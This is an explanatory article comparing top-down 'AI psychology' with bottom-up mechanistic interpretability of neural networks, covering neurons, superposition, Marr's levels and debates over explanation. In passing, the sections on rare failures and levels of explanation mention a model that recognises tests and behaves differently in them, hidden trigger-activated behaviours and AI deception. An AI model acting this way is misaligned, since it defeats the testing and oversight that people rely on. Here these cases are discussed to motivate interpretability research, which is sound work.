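# Top-down "AI psychology" and bottom-up neuron-level interpretation of neural networks

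## The two approaches and the terms they use

A neural network is a program that runs on a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers by adjusting them step by step until the network does its task well. The people who built the network can read every weight and still not know why it gives the answers it does. Researchers try to find out in two ways. Some work top-down, studying the finished system roughly as psychologists study people, by observing how it behaves in many situations, describing its character and working out what its internal states do. This is AI psychology, also called machine psychology, model psychology or LLM psychology (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of network behind chatbots). Others work bottom-up, trying to explain the network from its internal parts and the connections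 between them. This is called mechanistic interpretability.

The two approaches are usually called "top-down" and "bottom-up". The *AI Psychology* entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum that published much of the early writing on the subject, describes the field as the attempt to understand modern systems "from a top down perspective". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls mechanistic interpretability a bottom-up approach that examines features, neurons, layers and connections. Most of these terms have technical meanings that are easier to understand after seeing how a language model works.

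### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each input token with a list of numbers called the token's embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, each list has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

The lists then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, two types of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between tokens, so the list for "it" can take in information from the list for "dog" earlier in the sentence. Feed-forward layers, or MLP layers, work on each token's list separately. Both types add their output to the list instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the list is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and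 colleagues, 2021) calls this running list the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. To write a paragraph, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The numbers that arise on the way are activations. Weights stay put once training ends; activations change with every input.

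### What a neuron does

In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) define a neuron as a single unit that takes in several inputs and puts out one number. In a transformer, the word normally refers to the hidden units of the feed-forward layers. Each has a fixed set of input weights and a fixed set of output weights.

A neuron's input weights determine when it is active. The layer takes the dot product of these weights and the residual stream (it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products), then passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to get the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layer then multiplies the neuron's output weights, which are a fixed vector, by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

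Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, (3, −1, 4), and the neuron's input weights were (1, 1, 0). The dot product is 3 − 1 + 0 = 2, and ReLU leaves it at 2. If the output vector is (0.5, −1, 0), the neuron contributes 2 × (0.5, −1, 0) = (1, −2, 0), and the residual stream becomes (4, −3, 4). If a different input made the dot product negative, the activation would be zero and the neuron would add nothing.

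A whole feed-forward layer is the sum of many such contributions. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write it (leaving out some constants) as

FFN(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ

where x is the residual stream, kᵢ the input weights of neuron i, f the non-linear function, mᵢ the activation and vᵢ the output vector. The letters k and v stand for "key" and "value". They come from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which put forward the conjecture that each key matches some pattern in the text and its value favours the tokens likely to follow that pattern. A layer typically has four neurons for every number in the residual stream, a ratio that *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also gives. For the small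 GPT-2 that makes 3,072 neurons in each of 12 layers, or 36,864 in all.

Since the output vector never changes, a researcher can work out how it affects the prediction without running the model on any text. For a sample of output vectors, Geva's group listed the thirty tokens that each one promoted most. One vector in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi"; another promoted "which", "whose", "whom" and "where". Graduate students then searched the lists for 120 GPT-2 vectors for common themes. They could fit 37 percent of the tokens to a theme, compared with 16 percent for random vectors, so some of the apparent meaning in such lists comes from people's tendency to find patterns. The summed output of a whole layer was harder to interpret than its parts. Leaving aside function words and punctuation, the students could fit only 11.8 percent of its top tokens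 to a theme.

Many newer models compute the activation differently, by multiplying two dot products, a "gate" value and an "up" value. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) starts from this design. The activation can then be well below zero, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector. The output step is the same as before, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) still describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector.

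### Directions, features and circuits

A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A direction is a fixed arrow in that space, representing a pattern of activity across many numbers. A single neuron is the special case where the arrow lies along one axis. The dot product of a set of activations with a direction measures how strongly the activations point that way. The best-known example of directions comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty.

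There is no particular reason to expect a single axis of the residual stream to have a meaning, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the weights that read from or write to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is some reason to expect this of individual neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this a privileged basis, and adds that it makes it sensible to ask whether individual neurons have meanings but doesn't guarantee that they do.

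A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve in a picture or the fact that a text is in Hebrew. The definition has never been very firm. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) count any function of the input that gives a single number as a feature, though in practice they mean neurons and directions. Bereska and Gavves reserve the word for things that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Some properties also do not fit along a single direction. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, collects cases in which the days of the week and the months of the year lie on a loop, which needs at least two dimensions.

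A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that a researcher believes carries out a particular task. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Olah's group found a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. This circuit consists of the window detectors, the wheel detectors, the car neuron and the weights between them.

### Reading a network and intervening in it

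To build a probe, a researcher records a model's activations on many labeled inputs, such as statements marked true or false, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the label. Because a probe reads the activations without changing them, it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

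Other methods change something inside the model and observe the effect on its output. Ablation switches a part off, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to shift its behaviour. Geva's group did a version of this with neurons. They amplified ten output vectors in GPT-2, and the toxicity of its text fell by almost half. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Researchers can also record activations from one prompt and insert them into the model's run on another, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains. The same article reports that after researchers switch off one component, others sometimes take over its function, so ablating an important part can have little effect on the output.

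### Several concepts in one neuron

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, while polysemantic neurons respond to several that seem unrelated. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah's group considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle visual property and concluded that they do not, because images optimised to excite the neuron contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons make circuits very hard to follow. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

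Superposition is a hypothesis about where such neurons come from. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The smallest interesting case has three concepts, A, B and C, and two neurons. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so a third concept would seem to have no place. But three directions can sit at 120 degrees to each other:

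A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The reading for a concept is the dot product of the activations with its direction. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, and the readings for B and C are both cos 120° = −0.5. Those two unwanted readings are interference. A ReLU sets them to zero and recovers A perfectly. When A and B are present together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C. After the ReLU, only A and B remain, at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, so the activations are (0, 0) and every reading is 0.

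The arrangement therefore helps when concepts seldom occur together, and most concepts seldom do. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to compress and recover artificial features. When the features were nearly always active, the networks kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, in directions that were not perpendicular. Without the ReLU this never happened. Three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions formed the triangle above, and five formed a pentagon. The researchers also measured each feature's share of a dimension, which for features of length 1 is 1 divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. In the triangle each share is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the three shares add up to the two dimensions. Larger spaces can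 hold far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The first neuron is active (positively or negatively) for all three concepts, and the second is active for B and C, so someone who looked at each neuron separately would call both polysemantic.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that the two ideas are still worth keeping apart. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though the features don't overlap. The residual stream could also be crowded even if every neuron had only one meaning. In an example from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, by layer 25 of a 50-layer model it carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Researchers disagree about how much superposition explains about the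 neurons of real models. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, see ample evidence that networks use it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), holds that the field, himself included, misread the classic cases. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) responds to him with measurements on 23 models.

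### Units of study

If single neurons are hard to interpret, researchers can look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent activations as a combination of a few learned features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used one to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Researchers can also study larger units, up to the model's overall behavior.

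| Unit | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One hidden unit in a feed-forward layer | The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 |
| Circuit | Connected parts that carry out a task | Window and wheel detectors that feed a car detector |
| Learned feature | A direction that a second network finds in the activations | Hebrew text |
| Direction | A pattern across many neurons, which a researcher often derives from contrasting examples | Gender in word embeddings |
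| Persona | The character that a model presents and acts from | The helpful assistant |
| Behaviour | What the model does over a range of situations | Refusing a request in one wording and granting it in another |

The order is only rough, because a circuit can span many layers and a learned feature is itself a direction. Learned features differ from other directions in how people find them.

The persona is the least familiar unit. A model first trains on an enormous amount of text by many writers, and so learns to continue text in many voices. Further training then makes it answer as one character, its persona. *LLMs roleplay characters* (2026) summarises the "persona selection model", the view that understanding a language model's psychology mainly means understanding this character.

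Researchers who work at this level also use the term functional role, which means what typically causes an internal state and what effects it has. For example, a pattern of activity might appear when a request looks dangerous and make a refusal more likely. This description of its role holds whichever neurons carry the pattern. Three more terms come from experiments on whole models. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known trait so that they can check whether a method finds that trait.

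"Top-down" and "bottom-up" describe where an inquiry starts on this scale, but it can move from there. Bereska and Gavves describe the field as a spectrum, with behavioural work, which compares inputs with outputs, at one end and mechanistic work at the other. Between them are attributional work, which traces an output back to the parts of the input that influenced it, and concept-based work, which uses probes and steering to look for high-level concepts such as honesty in the activations. They class concept-based work as top-down, although it depends entirely on access to the network's internals. Bottom-up work can also address behaviour. Shone and Dunlap start from individual neurons and use them to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in a model.

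### How the two traditions began

The bottom-up tradition grew out of feature visualisation, in which a researcher starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to make a chosen neuron more active, until the image shows what activates it. Google's DeepDream images made the idea famous in 2015. In 2020, *Zoom In*, by Olah's group, turned it into a research programme with three claims: that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. The paper called these claims speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong.

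The group's standard of evidence was high, at least for the best cases. They gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. The neurons responded as expected to optimised images, natural photographs and artificial curves. As a curve rotated, one neuron stopped responding and its neighbour became active. The group could read a method for finding curves from the incoming weights, and later neurons used the output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, the group set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This work took thousands of hours for part of one vision model.

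Language models were harder to interpret. The 2021 transformer paper covered only models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, partly because its authors had had "much less success" with feed-forward layers. Learned features became the main way around the problem from 2023, and in 2026 several groups went back to studying neurons.

The top-down tradition has roots in ethology, the study of animal behaviour. In *Machine behaviour*, a review published in *Nature* in April 2019, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed an empirical science of how AI systems act, modelled on ethology. They also had practical reasons, since companies often keep their code and data secret, which leaves outsiders only inputs and outputs to study. They adopted the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions, about a behaviour's function, mechanism, development and evolutionary history, so their proposal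 also included the study of a system's internal workings.

*Machine Psychology* (2023) applied the methods of the behavioural sciences to language models in particular. It distinguished this from benchmarking, which ranks models by their scores, because psychological experiments are meant to find out what produces a model's answers, including the wrong ones. The name "LLM psychology" spread the same year through a series of forum posts, whose introduction, *Large Language Model Psychology*, announced a new research agenda with a behavioural approach. People immediately disagreed about what the field should study. One definition was the study of how a model simulates characters, but a critic in the discussion of *Large Language Model Psychology* found this too narrow, since a model's mistakes may reveal something about its methods even when no character is involved.

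Both camps compare themselves to the sciences of the mind, but they draw different lessons. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who wrote the *Preface to the Sequence on LLM Psychology*, sees psychology and neuroscience as complementary. He cites the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed how easily human memories change, and the neuroscientists Yoko Okado and Craig Stark, who in 2005 looked for the basis of such errors in the brain. He wrote that interpretability already followed the path of neuroscience, but AI lacked a psychology to go with it. Bereska and Gavves describe one approach replacing another in the history of psychology. In their account, behaviourism treated the mind as a black box for want of better tools, and a science of the mind's inner workings then took over.

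The comparison with neuroscience breaks down because researchers can have much fuller access to a model than to a brain. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights has roughly the equivalent of a complete wiring diagram of a human brain and a recording from every cell in it, which no neuroscientist has. Yet, as Quanta Magazine points out, those numbers are not an explanation, and they are little help in predicting how the model will answer the next prompt.

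## Arguments about the right level of explanation

Researchers who disagree about whether to work from the top down or the bottom up often borrow their terms from the vision neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), Marr argued that no one could understand perception by studying only neurons, and he distinguished three levels of explanation for any information-processing system.

### Marr's three levels

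The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why that is the problem to solve. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

One of Marr's own examples was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that it adds rather than, say, multiplies because the axioms of arithmetic match shoppers' expectations, such as that the total will be the same in whatever order their items go through the till. At the algorithmic level, the register could represent numbers and add them in different ways. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 89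 + 12. In decimal, a person adds 9 and 2, writes 1, carries 1 and ends up with 101. In binary, the same sum is 1011001 + 0001100 = 1100101. Roman numerals would need different steps again. At the implementation level, the register can use gears or silicon.

Marr used the levels to argue for starting at the top. He reasoned that a part's function depends on the purpose of the whole system, which can't be learned from the part alone, so a researcher needs a theory of the task before the parts make sense. He compared perception to flight, which no one could understand "by studying only feathers" without aerodynamics. This shows that feathers are not enough, but it doesn't establish how much studying them helps. Someone who knows all of aerodynamics still has to examine the wing to find out why a particular bird can't take off.

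Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models roughly as follows.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | Addition | Predicting the next token |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps does it use? | Decimal digits and carrying | Whatever best explains its systematic errors and its judgments of similarity |
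| Implementation | Which parts carry out the steps? | Gears or chips | Neurons, circuits and patterns of activity |

Some researchers see the computational level as a good starting point because people chose a language model's training objective and so understand it well. Researchers correctly predicted from the objective alone that GPT-4 would do better when the right answer is a common piece of text.

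Marr's levels fit a trained network less neatly than they fit a cash register. Someone designed the register to add. A network's training objective describes how it got its weights, but the finished network may do something much more specific. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that earlier attempts had applied Marr's levels to the learning process. They argue that the levels are trivial when applied to the finished network unless there is some way to interpret its internals, because the representations are just "the activations" and the algorithm is just "run the network". Ku and colleagues also accept that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

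Both camps are largely trying to describe the same middle level, so the levels don't line up neatly with the camps either. Psychologists reach this algorithmic level from above, through the error patterns in their experiments, and circuits researchers reach it from below.

### The argument from complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, draw a harsher conclusion than Marr did. They want the field to spend less on mechanistic interpretability and to plan on the assumption that it won't work. Part of their case is a list of methods that disappointed, from feature visualisation to sparse autoencoders. The rest is more theoretical, and begins with an argument that runs something like this:

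1. A complex system has a huge number of parts with many weak, non-linear connections between them, and it has properties that a handful of the same parts would lack.
2. Scientists who study such systems begin with the high-level properties. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and few psychologists add up the contribution of every neuron.
3. Large neural networks are complex systems.
4. Therefore researchers should begin with the high-level properties of networks.

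Premise 3 is hard to dispute. Premise 2, a claim about scientific habits, is only partly true. Weather forecasters use computer models that work at a level between molecules and storms, dividing the atmosphere into cells and applying the laws of motion and heat to each one. Biologists trace sickle-cell disease, which affects the whole body, to a change in a single amino acid of haemoglobin. Some phenomena in complex systems evidently have low-level explanations, though there is no guarantee that any given one does.

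He and colleagues offer two examples that seem to support the conclusion. Biologists have mapped all the neurons and connections of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map alone was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. And no one could discover the rule "steer to the average heading of your neighbours", which produces flocking, by studying one bird. The worm is a good example, but the birds fit less well because each bird follows the rule. People have to watch a flock to find the rule, but it then explains the flock's behaviour through what individual birds do.

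A coarse description works well when the differences between the parts cancel out. Temperature and pressure are enough for many predictions about a gas because it hardly matters which molecule is where. Whether the same is true of a neural network probably depends on the question. A coarse description may well be enough to predict the network's average score on a large test, but its response to one odd prompt could depend on a few neurons.

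Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. They infer that the components matter less than how they are organised. But a component can be important even if the system still works without it, as an engine is on a two-engine aeroplane that can fly on one.

They prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. This still requires examining the model's internals, so the disagreement is partly about how large the units of analysis should be. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the charge of reductionism for a related reason. Biologists explain organisms by their organs, organs by their cells and cells by their molecules, and all of these are mechanisms. Looking for mechanisms therefore doesn't require believing that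 the smallest ones are the most important. If they are right, the argument from complex systems counts against starting with single neurons, but much of mechanistic interpretability is unaffected.

Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level with the most "invariances", meaning the level where most stays the same from case to case. This is sensible, but finding that level takes measurement. If single neurons turned out to keep stable meanings across many kinds of text, following the advice would mean working at the level of neurons.

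### The argument from compression

Hendrycks and Hiscott's other main argument is that an explanation short enough for people to grasp can't capture an advanced model. The model's weights take up terabytes, while the explanation they have in mind is something like a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, people could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A short explanation must therefore leave out the unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often lie in those cases. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

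Part of this follows from counting. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2^8,000 explanations of that length. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so there are 2^8,000,000,000,000 possible files of that length, and nearly all of them have no kilobyte-long description that singles them out. But nearly all of them are also random noise, and a trained network is not, so the counting doesn't show how far a real model can be compressed.

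An explanation also doesn't have to reproduce the thing it explains. One sentence can explain that a telephone directory lists names in alphabetical order, each with a number, but that sentence can't be used to reproduce the entries or compress them. Similarly, a language model stores an enormous number of facts, but a good account of how it looks them up might be short.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a more general version of the worry, that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them grow until they are useless to people. This worry reflects a disagreement about what is inside a network, which argument alone won't settle. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is a mere assumption that a model reasons by specific processes that people could grasp. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and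 Jaburi instead hypothesize that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand.

Compression counts against top-down summaries too, and if anything more heavily. "The model plays a helpful, honest assistant" is much shorter than any circuit diagram and leaves out far more. If this summary correctly predicted 99.9 percent of a model's responses, it would still be wrong about a thousand in every million, and there is no reason to expect those to be the harmless ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that explaining things makes learners search for general patterns and overlook exceptions. This danger applies as much to summarizing a persona as to labeling a neuron.

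Top-down researchers could reply that their work never aimed at completeness. In their view, researchers can set safety objectives, then directly check and improve a model's compliance without fully explaining how it works. That seems reasonable, but bottom-up researchers can also say that they don't need a complete explanation. Someone who wants to know why a model refused one harmless request needs an explanation of that refusal, which may fit into a paragraph even if an explanation of the whole model wouldn't. Long explanations can be useful too, if people can search them for the part they need.

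The argument therefore doesn't apply to partial explanations used for limited purposes. But a partial explanation can't support a claim such as "this model will never help anyone build a weapon", because that claim covers every possible input, including strange ones. Supporting it would take a complete account of the model, or a proof that whatever the account omits can't matter, and either would be very hard to produce at any level of explanation.

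### Single cells or populations

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about brains. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a CCN conference session abstract by David Barack, John Krakauer and their fellow speakers, contrasts two views of how to explain thought. The Sherringtonian view explains thought through the actions of single neurons. It is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by the connections between nerve cells. The Hopfieldian view uses spaces of activity across whole populations of neurons. It is named after John Hopfield, who showed how a network can compute with activity spread over all its units.

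A well-known experiment shows the difference between single-cell and population accounts. Monkeys watch a cloud of dots, some of which drift in the same direction, and report the direction with an eye movement. On the single-cell account, neurons in one brain area respond to motion in a particular direction and pass signals to neurons in another area. Each neuron in the second area adds up the evidence for its own direction until the total reaches a threshold, and then the eyes move. However, many of these neurons don't seem to add anything up, and the running total emerges when researchers combine the activity of the whole group. The population account explains the choice by the path of that combined activity through a space of possible activity patterns, and it doesn't matter which cells carry the activity.

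Each side can accept the other's findings and still disagree about which explains which, so finding another readable neuron or pattern won't settle the argument. For example, rats have grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points as the animal moves around. A Hopfieldian can treat these cells as a by-product of how the population represents location, even though they seem to strongly support the single-cell view. A Sherringtonian can accept population patterns and expect to explain them by the cells and their wiring.

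Transformers allow a test that no one can perform on a brain. The rotation of the residual stream described in the previous section leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, so the stream's individual axes can't explain that behaviour. The Hopfieldian view therefore looks right about the residual stream. The test doesn't work for feed-forward neurons, and the question is still open for them.

### What makes an internal state a belief or a goal

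AI psychologists often use words like "belief" and "goal", and it isn't obvious what a researcher would have to find inside a model to justify them. Chalmers (2025) shows in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a list of active concepts is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition would not tell a researcher whether the system believes that a war has started, supposes it for the sake of argument, or wants it. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes.

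Attitudes such as beliefs and desires are widely thought to differ in their functional roles, or causes and effects. The belief that a shop is shut usually comes from seeing a dark window or a sign, and it leads a person who wants milk to go elsewhere. Two people can share this belief even if they have no matching neurons.

Chalmers also mentions a much simpler system, a thermostat that registers a temperature of 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. If it stores both as plain numbers on a chip, only their connections make one a reading and the other a goal. The air in the room changes the 60, and a hand on the dial changes the 70. Overwriting the 60 with 75 turns the heating off, whereas overwriting the 70 with 75 leaves it on.

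Philosophers have many theories of what gives an internal state its content, and Chalmers finds two main principles in them. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, so a unit that fires in response to cats represents cats. According to the use principle, a state's content depends on what the state brings about, so if amplifying the unit makes a model talk about cats, that is also evidence that the unit represents cats. The use principle also covers goals. Roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. Few philosophers now expect either principle to be enough by itself. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle tends to leave several interpretations open.

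If functional roles define beliefs and goals, no list of neurons can settle whether a model has a particular belief or goal. Researchers would also need to know what activates the neurons and what their activity causes, which depends on the rest of the network and, on some theories, on the world outside it. Still, someone with all the weights can in principle work out every cause and effect inside the network. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis posed the problem of working out an imaginary man's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about him. This is a thought experiment for a person, but Chalmers thinks it is closer to a real task for an AI model. He proposes a "thought log", a second system that would list a model's attitudes as it runs. In a game of chess, the log might record the goal of winning and a judgment, held with 80 percent confidence, that moving the queen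 to f8 will achieve it. A full log could be infinitely long, but people could query it for the entries that matter to them.

Some people object that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs. Chalmers responds by defining "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat can have them. Others object that anyone who knew the algorithm could predict a model's behaviour without mentioning goals. Chalmers grants that an explanation based on the algorithm will often predict better. But people may be unable to follow it, it won't show why the system acted as it did, and it can miss generalisations. Two chess programs with completely different code may both move the king to safety, and a description of the code would not show what they have in common.

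Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that current methods for looking inside a model can distinguish between attitudes such as belief and acceptance. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent, and act on this throughout the trial, without believing it. Beliefs stay the same across contexts and respond to evidence, whereas what people accept depends on the practical stakes. A probe that reads "true" from a model's activations could be detecting belief, acceptance, or something else, such as "experts widely believe this", which might fit the labels in the training data almost as well.

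Friedman and Duede argue that to test a hypothesis about a model, researchers have to change the stakes and the evidence and see what the model does. They can vary its training, standing instructions, prompt, tools and earlier conversation. The tests should be severe, meaning that the model would almost certainly fail them if the hypothesis were false.

Friedman and Duede also discuss a model that had selected "hat" as the final word of a rhyming couplet, although "cat" still influenced how it wrote the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this kind of evidence to show that the model lacks the commitment that comes with a human intention. Friedman and Duede interpret the same internal evidence differently, replying that people often keep a backup plan open while carrying out their first.

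These examples make a good case for varying the situation but a weaker one against looking inside the network, because researchers could also run the probe while they change the stakes and check whether its reading shifts. Friedman and Duede think that designing the data for this would be a research task in itself, which is a fair complaint about present methods. They still expect some important results from internal work, but don't expect it to provide the largest part of the explanation.

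### Behaviour underdetermines mechanism

The main argument for the bottom-up approach is that many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, one cash register might add prices while another looks up each total in a stored table that ends at 100. Customers who never spend more than 100 will see no difference. Someone who described both as adding machines would be right about every total up to 100, but would wrongly predict that the second register could also produce a total of 101.

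According to Williams and colleagues, this idea is a common motivation for mechanistic interpretability. Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, apply it to methods that explain an image classifier by fitting a simpler model to its inputs and outputs. Such a model may suggest that the classifier answered "cat" because of the pointy ears. That explanation fits the data, but the classifier may have used a different process, and an engineer can't use the explanation to find which part to change when the classifier goes wrong.

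Davies and Khakzar compare deep learning research to behaviourism because, in their opinion, most of it still assumes that studying behaviour is enough. Behaviourism could not account for how people acquire language, learn concepts or hold things in working memory. Davies and Khakzar still see a use for behavioural explanations, and call the two approaches complementary.

The problem is most serious for rare failures. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 triggers a bad response, and that testers draw 1,000 prompts at random. The probability that they miss it is

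(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

or about 90 percent. They would need roughly 30,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one bad response. After 1,000 clean results, all they could conclude with 95 percent confidence is that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, which is thirty times the true rate. Meanwhile, a model that answers a million such prompts a day would give about 100 bad responses daily. And all of this assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones. If the trigger is a phrase that testers never use, no number of tests will find it. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them is harder still to catch.

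Good behavioural research uses carefully chosen prompts rather than random ones. A child who counts on her fingers takes longer over 3 + 9 than over 3 + 2, while a child who knows the sums by heart may answer both equally fast. Both children give the same answers, but their timing shows which method they used. Williams and colleagues recommend similar studies of AI models, with tests that map unexpected behaviour in edge cases and look for the pattern of failures that a particular algorithm would produce. For example, a tester who suspected that a cash register looked up its answers in a table would try large totals, which the table might not cover.

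Underdetermination is a good reason to want access to a model's internals, but access doesn't remove the difficulty. Researchers who record activations on 1,000 random prompts have the same 90 percent chance of missing a behaviour triggered by one prompt in 10,000 as researchers who only observe outputs. The weights are present on every run, whether or not the trigger appears, so in principle someone could find the mechanism behind the behaviour without ever triggering it. In practice, they would have to recognise that mechanism, which in a language model means picking it out from billions of numbers.

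### Levels that constrain one another

Several researchers want work at different levels to be combined. Zhonghao He and colleagues argue that the levels constrain each other. Researchers who know what a system computes have fewer candidate algorithms to consider, and they can rule out more once they know its parts. For example, someone who finds gears with ten teeth in a cash register can guess that it works in decimal. When findings at two levels conflict, at least one is wrong or incomplete, so researchers know where to look next.

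He and colleagues use deception as an example. At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for an AI system, what function it serves, and which inputs lead to it. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how these combine to produce an answer. At the implementation level, they would ask whether these representations sit in particular parts of the network or are spread throughout it. In 2024, He and colleagues judged that most work had focused on implementation and that the computational level was relatively unexplored. Researchers who work in this order may claim to have found a "deception circuit" before deciding what counts as deception.

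Friedman and Duede retell a case from biology in which observing behaviour led researchers to a mechanism. Weakly electric fish sense objects in the dark through distortions in an electric field they generate. When two of them meet, each changes its field to avoid jamming the other's. Biologists first studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that signals this broad mainly serve communication, while prey produces local ones. When they tried local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they had missed in earlier experiments.

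Williams and colleagues add that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. They treat a division as a tool and would judge it by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, so the best division for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception. Their idea of a mechanism is broad enough to include the organisation of the whole system, and others share it. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that the usual divide-and-conquer strategy fails to show how trained systems work as a whole, and they recommend mechanistic interpretability as the remedy.

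This kind of pluralism is hard to object to, but it gives little guidance to anyone with a limited budget. The constraints can also be weak. For example, knowing that a model learned by predicting the next token rules out very few algorithms.

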